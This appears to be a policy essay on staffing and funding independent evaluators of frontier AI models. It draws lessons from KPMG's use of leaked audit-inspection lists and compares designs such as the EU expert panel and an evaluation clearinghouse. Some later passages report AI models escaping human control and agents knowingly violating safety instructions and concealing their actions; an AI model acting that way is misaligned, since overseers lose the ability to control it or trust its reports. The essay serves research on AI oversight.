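The oversight board inspected 50 of KPMG's audits in 2013 and found deficiencies in 23. KPMG wanted better results, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the team that inspected it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) describes what followed.

Before leaving the board, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, the areas it would focus on, and its criteria for choosing. On his first day at KPMG, colleagues took him to lunch and asked about the inspections. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from."

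The 2015 list arrived too late for KPMG to change most of the papers, but the next leak was more useful. In March 2016 a board employee phoned a former colleague who had moved to KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients on the new list. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), he was looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked information to the firm. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients but was still within the 45 days the rules allowed for assembling the files. Its staff used that time to review the papers for seven banks on the list and suggest changes.

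Inspectors did not criticize the way KPMG checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years, and they singled out two of the bank audits for their quality. After the leak came to light, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them, which showed that KPMG's inspection results had improved much more than its auditing.

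In February 2017 Sweet warned a KPMG partner that her audit was on the latest list. The partner suspected that the firm had confidential information, and her concerns reached KPMG's management. The board learned of the leak from management.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, which some KPMG auditors passed with less than 25% of the answers correct. KPMG had to hire an outside consultant to review its ethics controls, but it could go on auditing.

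The criminal cases later collapsed. An appeals court had ruled in a different case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans was not "property" under the fraud laws, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Courts then threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, and the government dropped its case against two others whom a jury had convicted, Bloomberg Government reported in 2024. One of the six had already served eight months in prison. If someone leaked a government institute's plans for testing an AI model, prosecutors might likewise be unable to treat those plans as property under the fraud laws.

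A cooling-off period would have prevented only some of this. If Sweet had waited a year, his 2015 list would have been useless, although the board's criteria for choosing audits might still have helped KPMG. The man who leaked the 2016 list still worked for the board, so no rule about former staff would have stopped him. But he was inspecting a different audit firm, and with tighter limits on access he might not have seen KPMG's list. METR already has such limits. The board could also have asked its staff to report job talks with audit firms, as the FDA asks its advisers to disclose jobs they are negotiating.

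AI evaluators could take another precaution, modeled on the replacement inspections. Suppose Keller helps write a government institute's private virology test and then joins a developer. The institute could keep a second set of questions that she has never seen and compare the developer's next model's scores on the two sets, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

### Who pays the oversight board

The audit firms that the board inspects pay only small fees to cover the cost of processing their paperwork. Most of the board's money comes from an annual charge on public companies and on brokers and dealers. Each public company pays in proportion to its market value. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore can't retaliate by withholding money. The board also has no financial reason to impose fines, because the money from them goes to scholarships for accounting students.

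The act lets the board pay its staff at rates comparable to private business. The board's chair earned $672,676 and its other members $546,891, salaries meant partly to attract experts from private accounting, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). High pay probably helped with recruiting, since an experienced auditor could join the board without a huge pay cut. But it didn't guarantee that people would stay, as KPMG showed when it offered Sweet a partnership.

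Much of this has changed since 2025. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, and the SEC later appointed a new board. In October the old members had offered to cut their pay by 20%. In January 2026 the SEC approved final cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. The chair now earns about $323,000 and the others about $317,000, near the bottom of METR's range for technical staff.

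The board's total budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the charge on companies and brokers fell by 18.4% to $306 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The budget reduces spending on recruiting and relocating employees. The acting chair, George Botic, expected the board to have fewer staff in 2026, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025).

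In his *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), Atkins said that the charge works like a tax on the companies that pay it, and that the board's mission was still crucial. CFO Dive reported that he wanted board members' pay to be closer to the "ethos of public service". There is a fair case for this, because half a million dollars is a lot for a public servant. But the board competes for accountants with firms that don't have to limit pay for that reason.

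The board's funding method protects it from the firms it inspects, but not from the SEC, which must approve its budget. The act also tried to protect board members from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. It is too early to tell whether the cuts will make inspections worse.

### Which rules could work for AI

Financial auditors have detailed standards, professional licences they can lose, and clients and investors who may sue them. AI evaluators have little of this so far. GAO found that even the quality of financial audits is hard to measure and usually becomes public only when a company gets into trouble.

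Several of the audit rules would still work for AI, because they concern who does the checking and who pays for it:

| Audit rule | A version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No side services | An evaluator doesn't sell consulting to the developer or help sell its products | It would exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic |
| Partner rotation | The lead evaluator changes every year or two | Few people can lead an evaluation |
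| Cooling-off | Evaluators who join a developer stay away from its outside tests for a year | Colleagues can still ask them for advice |
| Audit committee | Outside directors hire the evaluator | Directors represent the owners, not the public |
| Inspection | A separate body checks the evaluators' work | Nobody has agreed what good work is |

The ban on side services is the easiest rule to copy because it requires only a list of contracts, not agreement about how to test a model. Audit firms already have to tell the oversight board how much each client pays them for audits and for other work, and AI evaluators could publish the same kind of figures now.

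Five years would be too long for one person to lead evaluations of the same developer, since METR is only a few years old. Replacing the leader every year or two would limit the friendships that worry Chiodo and Edwards. METR could keep its access and most of its team, as an audit firm does when it replaces a partner.

Copying the cooling-off rule exactly could backfire. When an auditor joins a client during the cooling-off period, the audit firm loses that client. Companies have little to gain from causing this deliberately, because another Big Four firm will ask similar questions. If the same penalty applied to every job at an AI developer, a developer that disliked METR could disqualify it for a year by hiring one of its researchers. It would be better to restrict what the researcher does in her new job and let METR keep evaluating the developer. A one-year restriction would probably last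 long enough for many test questions to become outdated. It would do less to reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, since a researcher can easily wait a year for a job that pays several times as much.

An audit committee suits finance better than it suits AI safety. Shareholders lose money if a company's accounts are false, so directors who represent them have good reason to want an honest auditor. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims won't own shares in the developer, so its directors have less reason to want an honest evaluator. Having a committee of outside directors choose who tests the model would still be better than leaving that choice to the managers who built it.

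Inspection depends most on settled standards. The oversight board could call 23 of KPMG's audits deficient because the standards describe what an auditor should have done. An inspector of AI evaluators would struggle to decide whether ten days of testing was enough, or whether better prompts would have revealed a dangerous ability. But she could check whether the evaluators ran the tests they described, kept the results and disclosed their ties to the developer, and whether anyone changed the records afterwards. KPMG now locks its electronic papers within two business days of issuing a report, and an AI evaluator could do the same with its test logs.

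The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids a company's executives to fraudulently mislead or coerce their auditor. A similar law for AI could make it illegal to give an evaluator a safer model than the one customers will get and pretend they are the same. A court could enforce this law without deciding how anyone should measure risk.

All these rules would be hard to apply strictly while so few organisations can test the most capable models. The oversight board can exempt a firm from the ban on side services, case by case, if this is in the public interest and protects investors. An AI regulator would probably need the same power, and would have to use it more often until there were more evaluators.

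## Shared and publicly funded pools of experts

Regulators would need fewer exemptions if evaluators could borrow specialists from a shared pool. A public body could keep a list of experts, check their ties to developers and lend them out when a model needs testing. The European Union already has a pool like this. In the United States, researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to fund and supervise one.

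### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows at most 60 members. At least 48 of the 60 must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. On the Commission's list, seven countries have three members each, and 11 members come from elsewhere, one short of the limit of 12. A very good German or American evaluator may therefore have been left out because of her nationality. Qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list, from which the Commission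 can replace members who leave.

The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Each task usually goes to a lead author, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. Members can also start work themselves, for example on a warning about a dangerous model, but the regulation guarantees them only travel and living expenses for that. Nearly all of them need another job. If each could spare 20 working days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 days, about as much as five or six full-time people. The earlier estimate was that assessing six developers three times a year would take 27 full-time people.

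To apply, experts had to declare their employers, consulting work and research grants from the past five years, along with any shareholding above €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required them to declare the relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents. AI Office staff, unlike FDA staff, check applicants' publications and other public information for conflicts. The Commission can appoint someone with a conflict but exclude them from certain meetings, drafts or votes. It publishes all members' declarations.

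A contract with an AI company is a more serious problem. The call excluded anyone who had a contract with an AI system provider. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot. The regulation is more sensible because it bars only contracts that could affect an expert's independence. Keller could declare her data vendor, but she still could not declare the developer behind it.

### One request to the panel

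Suppose Keller gets onto the panel anyway, and the AI Office wants advice on whether a developer's virology safeguards work. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints Keller as rapporteur. She reads what the developer has published and finds that she needs its internal test results.

Keller can't demand the documents herself. At least 20 of the 60 members must first authorise her to ask the AI Office. She must show that she can't do the task without them and that she isn't asking for more than she needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission can order the developer to supply the documents, which only Keller and her two contributors may read, for a limited time. Her opinion goes on a public website, apart from anything that would reveal confidential business information or harm the EU's strategic interests.

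The developer doesn't choose Keller, pay her or approve her text, which is a big improvement on most of the arrangements described so far. But she depends instead on officials, who can turn down her request. The Commission can also appoint panel members to test the model directly.

If Keller decides that the model is dangerous, she can ask the panel to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, test the model or request changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). It needs the support of 31 of the panel's 60 members, a simple majority. If 20 members abstained because they had ties to the developer, Keller would need 31 of the other 40. Abstentions would have the same effect as votes against the alert, so having members with conflicts of interest abstain could make an alert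 harder to issue.

The panel has done little so far. It held a special meeting on October 9 about AI models that had escaped human control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU, and the changes they had made since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members first met in person on November 23, when they were still discussing the scope of their initial work. Applications to join the panel had closed more than 14 months earlier.

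The AI Office is also short of people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. That is about the size of METR.

### Other pools and the same names

The United Nations also has a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all regions. In September 2026 it published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel concluded that stopping the incident was "no assurance" that humans can reliably control AI agents.

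Other bodies share money or methods more than people. The UK AI Security Institute helps to fund METR, and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations have common standards. NIST, the US standards agency, tests models that developers submit. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's method is meant to make the models' results comparable while keeping the test data out of their training. A public tester that keeps its questions private avoids the problem Epoch AI had when OpenAI owned Epoch's mathematics test.

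Adding up the members of these pools would overstate how many experts there are. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Seven members of the EU panel, including Bengio, also co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which lists METR and Apollo Research among their affiliations. Five EU panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work or used to work at the same research centre in Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge.

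This overlap helps because people from METR and Apollo know how frontier models are tested and what developers tend to leave out. But their employers also work with the developers. METR has staff inside Anthropic, and Apollo charges developers for evaluations. The EU's independence rule covers an expert's own contracts, but she only has to declare payments to her employer. The Commission would have to decide case by case whether such members should sit out a question about Anthropic.

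### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system and could no longer choose their own auditors, because the clearinghouse would assign one to each audit.

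In a partly invented example, a developer tells the clearinghouse that it plans to release a model in ten weeks. The clearinghouse lists the accredited firms that have a virologist available, removes any with ties to the developer, and picks one of the rest at random. The firm proposes Keller. The clearinghouse checks her declaration of interests and pays the firm from the common fund. When she finishes, the developer can ask for hazardous details to be cut from her report, but the clearinghouse decides what to cut and publishes the report under her name.

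Auditors have much less reason to please a developer when audits are assigned at random. If five firms are equally qualified, each has a one-in-five chance of getting the developer's next audit, however harsh its last report was. If the developer chooses the auditor, a harsh report might reduce that chance to zero.

This benefit shrinks quickly in a small field. Suppose two of the five firms consult for the developer, a third is busy and a fourth has no virologist. The clearinghouse then has to assign the fifth firm every time, and that firm knows it. The hypothetical bank that couldn't replace its auditor had the same problem.

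The opt-in fee is a weakness, because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, which could give such developers a reason to join.

A compulsory levy would be more reliable and wouldn't cost much. If six developers split the cost of employing the 27 people in the earlier estimate at METR's salaries, each would pay about $1.3 million to $2.3 million a year. Public companies already pay a similar charge to fund the board that oversees their auditors.

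A levy would change who pays the specialists but wouldn't by itself increase their number. If it raised $50 million a year, it could pay for about 99 evaluators at the top of METR's salary range. If only 40 people were qualified, willing and free of ties to developers, the rest of the money could raise their salaries or train new people, but it couldn't produce another 59 evaluators within months. The assigned auditor would also need a legal right to examine the model, since a developer could otherwise pay the levy and still refuse access.

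### A supervised private profession

Brundage and colleagues would leave audits to private firms and nonprofits but create an "auditor of auditors" to supervise them. This would be a nonprofit modelled on the audit oversight board. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. Keller could perhaps earn a biology endorsement without learning to run a whole audit.

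Under this system, the developer would hire an accredited firm on standard terms, and the firm could bring in Keller as a subcontractor. The firm would check her for conflicts of interest, including whether she had left the developer too recently. The developer could correct factual errors in her draft but not influence its conclusions. The developer's board and executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public might get a summary or a redacted version. The supervisor could later inspect the firm's files.

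The developer would still choose and pay the firm. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger and want other payment models "urgently explored". They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, for instance when the developer alters the model. This is sensible, but the same few people would have to do more audits.

Supporters of a private market expect competition to improve methods. In December 2025 Fathom, which campaigns for independent AI assurance, arranged a briefing for congressional staff on a marketplace that would reward rigorous work, according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*. Whether the marketplace would reward rigour depends on the customer, because an investor or insurer wants to hear about a fault before it becomes expensive, while a developer about to release a model may want a quick pass.

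The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The EU is taking a small step towards supervising outside evaluators as a profession. In July 2026 the AI Office showed 19 organisations a proposal for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Developers would still choose their evaluators under the EU code, but a developer that rejected a high scorer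 as unqualified would find it hard to justify the decision.

### Government staff as a stopgap

The bill that Representatives Jacobs and Beyer are preparing would have the government do some of the verifying at first. It has no public text yet, so the steps below are a guess. A federal agency might borrow Keller from her university for a year, check her finances, and send her to test a model under a legal power of access. She would write her report as a government employee, and the agency would decide how much to publish. Once enough private verifiers had licences, the agency would hand the work over to them.

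Some of the agency's staff would probably move to the new verifiers, in which case the programme would also have trained evaluators for them. But the agency would first have to recruit these people on government pay, in competition with other employers.

The designs differ most in who chooses the expert:

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the expert | Who controls publication | Who checks conflicts |
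|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel | The EU | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse picks the firm | The clearinghouse, in the example above | The clearinghouse |
| Compulsory levy | All developers the law covers | A third party | Depends on the law | The third party |
| Supervised profession | The developer, for now | The developer picks an accredited firm | The firm, with redactions for the developer | The firm, subject to inspection |
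| Temporary government staffing | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency | The agency |

### What would still keep Keller out

None of these designs removes all four of the obstacles that have kept Keller from checking a developer's model:

| Design | Low pay | Exclusivity and secrecy | Developer's approval | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel | Remains, since it pays by the task | Remains | Mostly gone | Reduced |
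| Clearinghouse | Reduced | Remains | Remains for developers that stay out | Reduced |
| Compulsory levy | Reduced | Remains | Gone only if the law also grants access | Reduced |
| Supervised profession | Reduced | Partly reduced by standard terms | Remains unless a law or a customer demands audits | Reduced, but the developer still pays |
| Temporary government staffing | Remains | Remains | Gone if the law grants access | Reduced |

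Access to developers matters more than the number of experts in a pool. Three virologists with the Commission's legal powers could learn more than 500 whom no developer had to admit.

The secrecy column has changed least because all these designs regulate auditors and developers, while the agreements that bind Keller come from data vendors. A clearinghouse could solve part of the secrecy problem if every developer had to make its vendors send it the names of the specialists who had worked on the developer's projects. The clearinghouse could then tell an auditing firm whether Keller was eligible for a particular audit, without telling the firm or Keller who her client had been. It could check her ties to rival developers in the same way, which an evaluator working with one cooperative developer can't do.

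Keller could still guess the client if the clearinghouse rejected her for only one developer's audits. The register would also be a tempting target for thieves, since it would show who had helped train which models. But it would need to record only names, dates and hours, not the work itself.

### Capture, politics and shared mistakes

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, doubts that a public panel can stay independent. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that the Commission can't simply manage its experts' conflicts of interest, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. The group also expects developers to challenge decisions in court if the panel isn't objectively impartial, as happened in a recent pharmaceuticals case. A developer could therefore benefit from a conflicted expert's sympathy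 and later from the chance to overturn a decision she took part in.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues that the best people often have research grants or red-teaming contracts from industry, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have none. This is more convincing for small tasks than for votes that need many members. The Commission can probably find three people without industry ties among the 60, but an alert needs 31 votes, and some of those may have to come from people with ties.

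Slow hiring is a fair objection to public pools, since the Commission took more than eight months after applications closed to appoint its panel. Irwin reports that most Americans working on independent verification think government is too bureaucratic to evaluate AI quickly enough. But a standing pool is quicker to use than to create, because once the Commission has vetted 60 people and put others on a reserve list, it can appoint one of them without starting again.

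Political interference is harder to prevent by design. According to Irwin, many in the field fear that politics would get in the way of staffing and funding a government programme. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and it wants Congress to keep a meaningful federal role in supervising private auditors. But its proposed clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could appoint a head who lowered accreditation standards. The SEC's changes at the audit oversight board since 2025 show that a supervisor's leadership and pay can change quickly, even when a levy funds it.

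An international body might be harder for one government to control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative to create one that would monitor AI safety, which the EU backs and 20 other countries have signed. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, and most of the developers that such a body would want to monitor are American.

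A shared pool also gives the same experts access to many developers' secrets. If Keller tests six developers' unreleased models in a year, one careless conversation could harm any of them. The EU's rule that only three people may see a developer's documents limits the damage from each task, but it doesn't stop the same three from working on the next task. A waiting period between developers would help, but it would require more virologists.

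The last worry is that the same few evaluators would check every developer. Suppose any team of evaluators has a 20% chance of using a method that misses a dangerous ability. If one team checks all six developers, it has a 20% chance of missing the ability at all of them. If six teams with independent methods check one developer each, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.006%. In both cases, evaluators miss the ability at an average of 1.2 developers. But with six teams, at least one will almost certainly find it, and the other developers can then look for it.

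Real teams aren't independent, especially when five members of a panel come from the same research centre. A pool could assign a second team from a different background to a sample of audits. This would cost little if the second team repeated only the most disputable part of the work.

### Training evaluators

Public money is most useful where it increases the number of experts. The NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a US Commerce Department report, called for certifying AI auditors and giving researchers more computing power. The NTIA also wanted federal agencies to invest in people and tools.

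Subject specialists need little training to write good test questions, as SecureBio's modest entry requirements suggest. Evaluation scientists take much longer to train, and Irwin warns that training people to verify AI systems may take more time than many realise. A course can teach trainees how a test becomes contaminated, but they probably have to run a few tests on new models before they can spot it. They therefore need access to models, which developers control, and supervision from evaluation scientists who are already too busy.

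Training new evaluators could still make up for the lost time quickly. Suppose ten experienced evaluators each take on two trainees for two years and spend a fifth of their time on each. The field loses eight years of experienced work and gains 20 evaluators. Even if half of them leave for developers, the other ten make up the lost time in less than a year. But the field loses the experienced evaluators' time first, just as the new audit duties begin.

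If ten publicly trained evaluators went to work for developers, the public would have paid to train the developers' staff. A funder could require trainees to work for an evaluator or a government institute for three years or repay the cost of their training. That requirement might deter good applicants, and a developer could easily cover the repayment with a signing bonus. Better access and interesting work would probably retain more trainees.

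### Using AI to save experts' time

AI could also help existing experts get more done. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, and suggest that AI could summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could then learn from a developer's internal messages whether staff had raised concerns, without reading all of them.

How much this helps depends on how much of the work only the expert can do. Suppose an audit takes Keller 100 hours, with 60 spent grading routine answers and 40 spent choosing questions and judging hard cases. If AI cuts the grading to six hours, and checking a sample of its grades adds ten, the audit takes 56 hours. The earlier estimate of 54 part-time biologists would then fall to about 30. Even if AI did all the grading instantly and perfectly, Keller would still need 40 hours, so the field would need about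 22 biologists.

METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, which suggests that the remaining expert hours will be hard to reduce. A brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. An auditor would be unwise to let such a model grade itself, or to rely on its summary of its developer's records.

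Keller could have models from two rival developers grade each answer separately, then read the answers they disagree on. She would also need to read some they agree on, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.
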